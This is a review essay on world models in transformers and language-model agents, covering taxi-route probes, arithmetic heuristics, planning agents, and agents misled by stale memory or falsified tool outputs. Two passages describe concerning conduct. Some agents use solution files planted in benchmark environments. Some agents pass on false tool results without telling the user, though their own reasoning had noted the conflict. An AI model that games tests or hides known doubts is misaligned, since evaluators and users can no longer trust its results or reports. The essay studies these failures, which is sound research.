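Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by changing its activations. Suppose a probe indicates that a network steering a taxi represents its position as intersection X. The researchers change the activations to those typical of intersection T and leave everything else alone. If the network now chooses the correct turn for T, it uses this representation to steer. If it still chooses the correct turn for X, it doesn't use the representation to steer. The researchers also try random changes of the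 same size, because any large disturbance might alter the turn.

We cannot tell from behaviour alone what a network represents, because an agent can behave well without a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it stores nothing about the board. An agent can also behave badly with a good model, just as a walker with a perfect map can take a wrong turn after mistaking one junction for another in fog.

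### Taxi rides and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. Each training example described a ride by its origin, its destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast", and the transformers learned to predict the next turn. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

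Three transformers were trained on different kinds of taxi routes: shortest routes, shortest routes calculated after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. All three passed the usual tests. Their preferred next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could usually recover the taxi's position.

Vafa and colleagues then added a stricter test called sequence compression. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination allow the same continuations. The test checks whether the transformer accepts the same continuations after both routes, counting a turn as accepted if the transformer gives it a probability above 1%. They also tested detours by replacing some of the transformer's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

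| Training rides | Position recovered by probe | Compression score | Valid rides with 10% detours | Valid rides with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 6% | 0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 92% | 0.05 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 51% |

The random-walk transformer did best but still failed the compression test half the time. To reconstruct the map its routes implied, Vafa and colleagues had it generate routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and drew the streets needed for them. Their program added false streets only when real ones could not account for a route. The map included some streets that ran east but were labelled northwest, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

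Occasional random mistakes did not explain this. When Vafa and colleagues randomly relabelled turns in correct routes, at the same rate as the transformer's errors, they got a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the transformer was very far from having recovered the street map. But they did not simulate a driver who has a perfect map and is sometimes wrong about where she is on it.

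### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, searched the random-walk transformer's activations for such a map. The model has 48 layers, and each layer produces 1,600 activations at each step of the ride. For every intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in a 1,600-dimensional space.

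They could then locate the taxi by finding the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. In layer 18, this method was right 99.7% of the time on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, it was right on at least 90% of visits.

To find out whether the transformer uses this position, they stopped the taxi one move from its goal, at X, and edited the activations towards T, an intersection one move from the same goal in a different direction. The edit was

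h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where h is the list of activations and u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. In a test on 200 such scenes, the transformer chose the correct move from T in 93% of cases after the edit, in none without it, and in 8% when the edit used random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half the scenes for 94% of the intersections they could test.

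The internal map includes streets as well as places. Beckmann and colleagues recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections from each intersection's average activations. They also trained probes to predict which intersection each legal move would lead to, which were right 89% of the time at intersections left out of their training. The transformer represents what follows from a state and an action, as a world model must, while the criteria of Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state.

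The transformer also has a signal for the goal's direction, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They could read the goal's bearing from this signal with a median error of 18°. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi went that way, again with a median error of 18° over up to 12 moves. When they removed the compass, at least 99.5% of moves stayed legal, but the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

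These two signals amount to a simple rule of taking a legal street that leads towards the goal. A desert ant heads home in a similar way, using its running estimate of the nest's direction. An agent can follow such a rule without comparing whole routes, so finding an accurate map in the transformer does not show that it plans with the map.

### How the model loses its place

The transformer still made an illegal move on 8.5% of the "stress rides" that Beckmann and colleagues generated between distant intersections. An error rate of only about one move in 675 would be enough to produce this figure if errors were independent and each ride lasted 60 moves. But more than half of the errors occurred when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 more to go. An illegal move was about 24 times as likely in these states as in others. They made up 5.4% of the states in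 stress rides, but only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides like the ones used in training.

The cause is how the transformer stores the intersections. It represents each of the 4,516 intersections as a direction, and most of the variation among these directions fits into 244 dimensions. At most 244 directions can be at right angles to each other in that space, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages only 48°.

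Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength s, and the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of some wrong intersection is c. The wrong intersection then registers with strength cs even if there is no noise. It becomes the strongest signal when the noise along its direction exceeds

s − cs = (1 − c)s

With s = 360 and c = 0.65, noise of 126 is enough. For an almost unrelated intersection, with c = 0.08, the noise has to reach 331, or only 157 if the true signal weakens to 171. In stress rides, the signal weakened sharply when the taxi was far from its goal after many moves, and the noise grew with the number of moves.

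The table gives typical values when a wrong intersection became the strongest.

| Result | Strength of true signal | Cosine with true direction | Legal moves in common | Share of all illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless confusion | 360 | 0.65 | All | None |
| Confusion with a less similar intersection | 244 | 0.38 | About a third | 25% |
| Confusion with an unrelated intersection | 171 | 0.08 | None | 29% |

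Most of these confusions were harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the intersections were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the taxi is at a corner where it can go north or west, and the transformer briefly represents it at another corner with the same two options, whichever move the transformer picks will be legal, though it may not be the best one.

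The transformer can then recover because it computes its position partly from the positions it represented over the last several moves. Beckmann and colleagues could read the current position correctly only 15% of the time when they erased all the earlier ones, but 92% of the time when they kept the last six.

Another 24% of illegal moves occurred because weaker signals for wrong intersections influenced the choice, even though the signal for the true intersection was still the strongest. Removing the noise from these states cut the probability of an illegal move by 90%. A further 16% occurred late in a ride, when a signal that promotes stopping had become active and the noise was unusually strong.

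### What repairing the position fixes

If the transformer fails because it loses track of its position, supplying the true position should prevent the failures. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the correct intersection's direction to the activations after every move.

| Test | Original | With position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reached the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% |
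| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The repair prevented about two thirds of the failures on stress rides but only about a quarter of those on detour rides. In the detour test, the experimenters overruled the transformer three times out of four, and it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. Each forced move disturbed its position only slightly, but together they took the taxi far from its goal along unlikely routes. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kinds of position error in this test, so the repair may have been too weak to correct them all. Some of the remaining failures may have other causes.

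Their explanation of the compression test is more convincing. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes the same and moved only the destination, the compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest. The test requires the transformer to accept every step of 30 continuations, which for distant destinations are about 85 moves long, or 2,550 steps. If the steps were independent, the transformer would need a 99.97% chance of accepting each one to pass half the time. A low score can therefore mean that it loses track of its location later in the ride, even if it correctly represented the two routes as ending at the same place.

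Vafa and colleagues were right that the transformer would be unreliable under detours, but wrong about why, at least for the random-walk model. That model's map is accurate, but the model fails to locate its position on it. It therefore probably needs training on long rides that are still far from their goal, rather than exposure to more of the streets, which would be the remedy for a bad map.

### What one type of model can show

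The random-walk transformer shows that a network can have an accurate map and still behave as if it did not, so incoherent behaviour does not prove that a network's model is incoherent. It does not show that accurate maps are common, because the conditions favoured learning one. Manhattan has a finite number of intersections, each turn always leads to the same place, and the transformer was trained on 91 million rides through this one city.

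The same methods worked much less well on the transformer trained on shortest routes. Only 13% of its intersections met the 90% standard for reading position, and probes predicted the next intersection correctly 24% of the time. This model's map may really be poor. But Vafa and colleagues recovered the position in their shortest-route model 91% of the time with a trained classifier, so part of the difference may come from how the two groups read the activations.

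Shortest routes leave out most of the mistakes a driver could make, so a transformer trained on them rarely has to represent what happens after a wrong turn. Random walks include wrong turns, which probably explains why a transformer trained on them learns a better map and handles detours better.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar mismatch in language models that solved puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was only 0.21. Given the taxi result, this low score doesn't establish whether GPT-4 represented the seats coherently.

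### Training a network to predict its own next state

A transformer can look back at every earlier turn, so ordinary training does little to encourage a compact summary of where the taxi is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training objective that does encourage one. The transformer still learns to predict the next turn, but it also learns to make its next internal state predictable from its current one and the turn taken. A small additional network predicts that next state during training, and the transformer can run without this network afterwards.

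If both kinds of prediction are perfect, the internal state provably contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. In the taxi task, the transformer could then discard the list of turns and keep only its internal state.

They trained transformers on the random walks and compared this method with ordinary training and with training to predict several turns ahead.

| Training | Valid routes between new pairs | Compression score | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
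|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns ahead | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next turn and next internal state | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The new method gave the best compression score, but training the model to predict several turns ahead worked equally well under detours without improving compression, so compression does not explain the whole gain. Teoh and colleagues also trained for six passes through the data, compared with one in the original study by Vafa and colleagues. Longer training may account for some of the improvement, because even with the ordinary training method, their transformer completed 85% of rides with random detours, against 74% in the original study.

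Beckmann and colleagues compared two transformers of equal size, one with ordinary training and one with the new method. Probes identified the next intersection correctly 82% of the time in the first and 95% in the second, but success under detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The new method seems to have made the model's internal map considerably more accurate while hardly improving its navigation.

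### Arithmetic by many small rules

In other networks, researchers have found collections of simple rules instead of the general procedure they might have expected. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They ran a model on one problem, replaced the activation of one component with its value from another problem, and measured how much the model's answer shifted. The few components with large effects accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could already solve.

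In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 1.5% of the total. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others responded when an operand was even or fell within a certain range.

Several patterns together can give an answer that none gives alone. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 140 to 165, and a third boosts numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. This is closer to tallying than to take-the-best, because the network adds up many weak cues instead of stopping at the first good one.

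Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons to check that they cause the model's answers. Before this, the model got about 95% of the test sums right. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fitted the pattern, and by less on other sums. The model could often still answer correctly because the neurons for other patterns were still on.

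Sums that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than sums it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But together those neurons gave the correct answer less support, and some neurons failed to respond to sums that fitted their pattern.

These results depend on categories the researchers chose. They counted a neuron as following a pattern if its activity overlapped with that pattern by more than 60%, so many matches are approximate. The models also treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard for them to add or subtract digit by digit. A model that reads one digit at a time might have learned a different method.

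### Which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules in how seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters compare quantities. The task has an obvious exact method, which is to convert both quantities to the same unit.

For quantities r₁u₁ and r₂u₂, where r is the number and s(u) is the size of the unit, the correct answer depends on the sign of

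[log r₁ − log r₂] + [log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)]

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the brackets are about 1.96 and −2, so the sum is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the sum was far from zero and made many more errors when it was close to zero.

Those errors alone do not reveal the method, because a model that converted the units with a little noise would also make most of its mistakes on close comparisons. But its preference would then depend only on the sum. Sasaki and colleagues tested this by predicting how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models, preferred each answer when comparing metric lengths. For close comparisons, the sum explained 2% of the variation in preferences, while two cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%.

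When two lengths are nearly equal but have different units, one has the larger number and the other has the larger unit. The success of the crude cues therefore suggests that the model's answers are consistently biased towards either the larger number or the larger unit. Each cue is a reasonable heuristic for everyday comparisons, where a kilometre is usually longer than any length people would give in centimetres.

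Sasaki and colleagues also found parts of the activations that corresponded to the two brackets. When they replaced these with values from other questions, the model's answer tended to change as the new values implied. Replacing the parts that corresponded to the two converted lengths worked less well, though still better than chance, so the model seems to represent the converted lengths to some extent. The experiments only cover models that answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first could convert the units in that text.

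### Othello and the orbits of planets

Researchers have found both a world model and a collection of heuristics in the same kind of network, a transformer trained on Othello moves. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. Kenneth Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. They could recover the position of the discs from its activations, and when they altered the represented position, the predicted moves changed to fit. Nikankin and colleagues report that a 2024 analysis found that the transformer predicts legal moves using many heuristics.

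These findings are compatible, because the network could use a set of narrow rules, each covering a few squares, to calculate an accurate representation of the whole board.

The training games also matter. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two Othello transformers that simpler tests had rated about equally. The one trained on artificially generated games did well and kept playing legally after forced moves. The one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately after such moves. Championship games, like the shortest taxi routes, probably contain too few mistakes to teach a network what follows them.

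Li and colleagues allow for networks that mix a world model with heuristics. They define a world model by exact equations, but note that networks rarely compute any task perfectly, so in practice the equations hold only approximately. A network might use its representation of the board for most positions and a shortcut for some familiar openings. The question of whether it has a world model would then have no single answer, and researchers would have to find out which inputs it uses the model for. An intervention that succeeds 93% of the time is consistent with such a mixture, although the 7% of failures may also be due to an imperfect edit.

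*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested a transformer for a world model by giving it a new task. The researchers first trained it to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well, and then trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits, its predicted forces should have followed Newton's law of gravitation, but they did not. The researchers concluded that the transformer had learned heuristics specific to its original task.

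The transformer did not need to represent forces to predict orbits. Kepler described the orbits of planets accurately before Newton explained them, so a network can predict orbits well from their shape and timing. The result is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee knowledge that carries over to new questions. It is weaker evidence about what the transformer represents because, as in the first taxi study, a network may contain a representation that a little further training does not put to use.

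Vafa, Chang and colleagues also found that networks tend to group together states that allow the same next moves, which they viewed critically. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi transformer, where it existed alongside an accurate map and made confusions less harmful. The grouping also appeared early in training. The transformer first learned which moves were legal, and later learned to tell apart intersections with the same legal moves.

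### Planning in model-free agents

Theory indicates that a sufficiently general agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. The best evidence of planning comes from a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues examined this agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They could read from its activations which way it would later move onto each square and which way it would push boxes off that square. These predicted routes developed over several internal steps, and the agent often solved more puzzles when given extra steps before moving. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow the new one.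 This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, although its designers built in no world model or search procedure.

The evidence from a more open-ended environment is weaker. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, Harvard's Kempner Institute, 2026) describes a model-free agent that searches for food and water on a 96 × 96 grid while avoiding predators. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Food grows in patches that run out and slowly recover, and each time the agent dies, it starts again in a new arena.

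In each new arena, the agent first looped out from its starting point and back, in a new direction each time. Later it mostly travelled straight between patches it had already found. It was more likely to return to a patch if it had been there recently or had found plenty of food there. The reward gave it no incentive to explore except to survive. Foraging insects and rodents show a similar change from loops to direct journeys.

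Simmons-Edler and colleagues could also predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal activity. They interpret this as a strong sign of planning, and note that training gave the agent no forward model and no reward for planning. But training did teach the agent to track its position relative to the starting point, which would help it find remembered patches.

An observer can often predict an agent's route even when the agent has not compared any alternatives. The foraging agent could remember one good patch and head straight for it, which would make its route predictable as soon as it set off. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a planned route is hard to distinguish from a simple heuristic by behaviour alone, but their neural evidence comes from decoding, and they describe no intervention on the predicted route. Researchers could change the represented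 destination, as in the Sokoban test. If the agent then went to a different patch, the representation would be guiding its journey. To show that the agent plans, they would also need evidence that it had considered more than one patch before it left.

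## Language-model agents in controlled tests

The Sokoban and foraging agents each learned one kind of task from rewards. A language-model agent combines a model trained mostly on text with software that connects it to tools, websites or a simulated world. At each step, the software gives the model its task and a record of what has happened. The model usually writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a search query, a command or a move. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

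The language model can itself serve as a world model. Zhu points out that its training text describes many actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can also teach it what tends to follow from an action. Engineers can also supply an external world model, such as a stored map, notes from earlier sessions or a simulator that the agent calls as a tool.

The robot in *Follow the Signs* (January 2026) combines these sources to find a numbered room. It records open space, obstacles, signs and room numbers, and a language model uses these records to predict where the room is likely to be. The robot takes one step towards that area, then looks again, and it gives older predictions less weight. If each prediction lost 10% of its weight per step, one made ten steps ago would count for 35% as much as a new one. Once the robot sees the room, it ignores the predictions and takes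 the shortest path there.

### An exact simulator that agents used badly

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether agents benefit from a simulator. All nine models tested can read images. The four agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try a move and see its true result without consequences.

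Each agent ran in three modes. In the first, it was not told about the simulator; in the second, it could choose to use it; and in the third, it was told to simulate every action before taking it. The table gives each agent's average success over the four tasks and the share of episodes in which it used the simulator when use was optional.

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Episodes with optional use |
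|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | almost 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could use the simulator, and all nine did worse when they were required to use it. The averages fell by as much as 8 percentage points with optional use and 25 with required use, although Qian and colleagues summarise the losses as "up to 5%". Each agent attempted each episode only once per mode, so changes of a point or two may be due to chance.

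The turn limit probably explains part of the loss when simulation was required. Each episode allowed at most 15 turns, and a simulation used up a turn just as a real action did. When required to simulate, GPT-4o mini ran about 12 simulations in an average episode of 14 turns, leaving only about two real moves. GPT-5 simulated much less, and its performance fell much less. On the frozen lake, a short task, simulation raised GPT-5's success rate from 77% to 89% when it was optional and 91% when it was required.

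The agents also answered four sets of multiple-choice questions about the layout of objects in pictures. The simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that produced images of any change the agent described. Five of the nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, used it for fewer than 1% of questions, while the two Llama models used it for more than a third. Optional access to the simulator changed average accuracy by at most one point, and requiring its use lowered average accuracy by at most four.

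Qian and colleagues report that agents misused the predicted results in about 15% of cases. Some kept replanning or repeated the same actions. Others used the simulator to confirm a single guess, whereas a planner would have compared several actions. GPT-4o sorted most of the cases by cause and agreed with human judgement on 82% of the 60 cases used to check it, so these explanations are less certain than the success rates.

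The simulator in the agent tasks made no errors, so the losses came from the agents using it badly. Labiosa and Hanna's meta-policy learned from experience when planning was worthwhile, whereas these agents had only instructions and a few demonstrations.

### An outdated map and a clear view

In August, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested agents with an unreliable map in *When Memory Lies*. They also used a frozen lake, an 8 × 8 grid. The agent received a written memory with one entry for each cell, such as a note that the ice there was safe. They then turned some safe cells into holes and some holes into safe ice. At every step the agent could see the whole current grid as well as its memory, so it could have ignored the memory without losing any information.

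The table shows how often agents fell into a hole when clustered changes made about nine of the 64 entries wrong. The agents read the current grid as text. Each figure covers 250 attempts.

| Model | No memory | Outdated memory | Memory after the model removed entries it judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
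| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

The outdated memory made every agent less safe, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o's fatal attempts with the outdated memory averaged 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, which suggests that it was walking directly into holes its memory listed as safe. But when cells changed during the attempt instead of before it, GLM-5.1 did slightly better with the outdated memory than with none.

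These agents could usually recognise a wrong memory entry when Sun and Zhang asked them to check it against the text of the grid. Checking the memory before setting out prevented most of GPT-4o's extra deaths, although it had the same information while walking. Giving it a perfect list of the wrong entries brought no detectable further improvement. GPT-4o also died in 28% of attempts with no memory at all, so it often failed to avoid holes that the grid showed.

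The check became much less reliable for some agents when they saw the grid as a picture. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1, Qwen3.6-Plus still reached 0.887, but GLM-5.1 fell to 0.067. GLM-5.1 rejected about 5% of the entries that described a cell as safe, whether the picture showed ice or a hole there, so it was not using the picture to correct a bad map.

Even a correct map can lower an agent's success rate. In *CitySeeker* (December 2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B searched city streets for places that would meet a person's needs. With a map added to the street views, they followed the expected route more closely but completed fewer tasks. A model would often infer from the map that it should turn left but then choose the view straight ahead, even though its instructions identified the left-hand view.

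### Old notes that look new

Agents that work for the same person over many sessions often keep notes, and these go out of date too. In September, Hu and Ramachandran (2026, *The Memory Trust Gap*) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, an agent had to book a meeting room. Its prompt included an old note that gave Room A and a current entry, marked as authoritative, that gave Room B, so the agent did not have to look anything up.

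The smallest model followed an unaltered old note 19% of the time, and the other three practically never did. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more current, for instance by dating it later than the authoritative entry. The smallest model followed the most convincing version 63% of the time, and the largest followed it every time.

The larger models read the dates correctly, and a note dated just one day later than the current entry was enough to mislead them. Preferring the most recent information works well when dates are accurate, but in Hu and Ramachandran's test a later date was no longer a reliable sign of the truth, and the models that used dates best were misled the most. It is debatable whether this is a fault in the models, since a person might also pick the newer of two conflicting entries. Resolving the conflict before the text reached the model gave nearly perfect accuracy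 at all four model sizes.

Real notes often go out of date without any entry that openly contradicts them. If a user mentions moving to another city, an agent should stop relying on its note about the user's gym. *STALE* (May 2026), a benchmark, tests such implied changes one at a time. Hu and Ramachandran report that the best model scored 55.2% on it.

### Tools that return wrong results

Search engines and calculators give an agent fresh observations, unlike stored notes, but those observations can be wrong. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when they are. They kept the agent, its instructions and its tools the same, and changed only what the tools returned.

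In one test, two agents scored lower when their tools returned unrelated pages than when they returned no information. The questions required facts from several pages, and answers were scored by how many words they shared with the correct one. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct pages, 22.3 with no information, 9.5 with pages on the right topic that did not contain the answer, and 4.7 with unrelated pages. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct pages, 52.7 with no information and 2.8 with unrelated pages. A low score could mean a wrong answer or no useful answer, so these figures do not show how often the agents believed what they read.

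The Qwen agent recovered to 39.1 when only the early results were misleading and later searches returned correct pages. Accurate new observations can correct an early mistake, as they can for a planner that observes the real state after every step.

In September, Yang, Song and colleagues counted how often agents pass on a false result from a tool (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026). They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with three tools: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a tool that ran code to do arithmetic. In the main condition, they replaced the relevant part of each tool's result with something false but plausible.

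| Tool | Correct without the tool | False result used in the answer | False result used where the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 used the false result about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they used it 33% to 40% of the time.

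Following a tool is often sensible. If a search gives the right answer 95% of the time, a model's memory gives it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, then only the search is right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of cases and only memory is right in 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. When exactly one of them is right, an agent that always sides with the search will therefore be right 89% of the time. Yang and colleagues put the false answer in the search results every time, which is a much harsher environment than agents normally face when they use search.

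Some errors cannot be excused this way. When the false search result was an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents still used it 12.6% of the time. Six models used a false calculation 40.2% of the time when the code tool returned it, but only 1.8% of the time when it was in the user's message. Agents had tools in only one of these two conditions, but the gap suggests that they respond strongly to a number's source and give too little attention to whether it is plausible.

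### Errors without an error message

Agents notice faults more often when a tool returns an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested reasoning and standard versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 on tasks such as booking travel or managing files, with one fault introduced into each task. Some faults produced an error message, for example when a tool timed out or was no longer available. In others, the tool seemed to work but returned a wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

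Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent fault. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an added fault, partly because the tasks themselves produced some real errors. If such reports were equally common in all trials, the agents noticed about 88% of the faults with an error message and 44% of the silent ones.

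The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard versions but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two recovered equally well. Kraishan counted a recovery when an agent finished with the same result as in its own fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, and a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. Each fault happened once and the tools then worked normally, so these results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents can often recover from a brief error.

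Instructing agents to check results has had mixed success. Telling Kraishan's agents to check each result did not change how often they noticed a fault. Yang and colleagues' more specific instruction, to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, reduced the use of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4% and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

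### Good cues that agents ignore

Agents can also fail by ignoring an accurate cue. In April 2026, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues put complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks (*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*). In the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the help text listed a command that would return the solution.

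The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A. On Terminal-Bench, they came across the solution in about 80% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, they saw the help text in more than 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

Training that discourages cheating is unlikely to fully explain why an agent leaves a solution unused. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of attempts with a low reasoning setting and 37% with a high one. On software tasks, agents used the solution less when they had a special editing tool as well as the command line. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a familiar tool tend to use it without first examining their surroundings.

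*MIRAGE-Bench* (July 2025) describes a similar failure. When an action had an unexpected result, many agents overlooked it and continued with their original plan. For example, an agent might mean to press one button but type the code for another. Such an agent receives an observation at every step but has the same weakness as one that carries out a long plan without observing the results.

### Knowing and doing

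Some of these agents worked out the right answer but then acted on a wrong one. A model that works out a sum in its own text has in effect predicted what the code tool will return. The models tested by Yang and colleagues did this correctly 85.3% of the time, but on the problems they could solve, they still replaced their own answer with a false result from the tool about a third of the time. This tests next-step prediction only in arithmetic, where the rules never change, so it is weak evidence of how well the models predict the effects of actions on a website or in a room.

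Agents' written reasoning shows the conflict more directly. When two Qwen3 reasoning models answered with a false result from the code tool, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, respectively, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across the search and code tasks, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of answers based on false results.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried in October to measure the gap between knowing and doing. Their agent, based on gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid that it could see in full. They used probes to estimate q(s), the probability the model gives to being in each state s. From the agent's past choices they estimated g, the value it places on each state. The belief-action gap is

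max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where a is the action the agent took, T(s, a) is the state it leads to, and E is the average over the states according to q. The gap is zero if the agent took the best action by its own beliefs and values.

Suppose an agent believes it has an 80% chance of being at X and a 20% chance of being at Y. Going right is worth 10 from X and nothing from Y, while going up is worth 4 from either. Going right therefore has an expected value of 8, so an agent that goes up has a gap of 4 between the best expected value and that of its choice. If it could learn its location before choosing, its expected value would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The additional 0.8 is the value of that information, and missing it doesn't reflect a fault in how the agent chooses.

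Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. However, the probes recovered the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% after. Reasoning therefore seemed to improve the choice of action without improving the model's representation of the agent's position.

These numbers depend on how well Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's values. In states left out of the fitting, their estimates predicted the agent's action 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time, so the gap before reasoning is hard to interpret. The probes' task was also easy in one respect, because the prompt stated whether the agent was carrying the key.

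In three cases where a language-model agent walked into a wall, the model was asked separately about the direction it had chosen, and it correctly answered that the way was blocked. In each case, the model could predict that the move would fail but still chose it. Because these cases were selected, they cannot show how common this behavior is.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

An agent in a new environment with neither a map nor a reliable tool has to learn the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, released in March 2026, tests this with simple games that come without instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do and what its goal is. People can solve all of the games, but the foundation reports that no leading model scored more than about 0.5% at release.

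*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Such a large improvement in six months is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from the earlier failures, many of which come from models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

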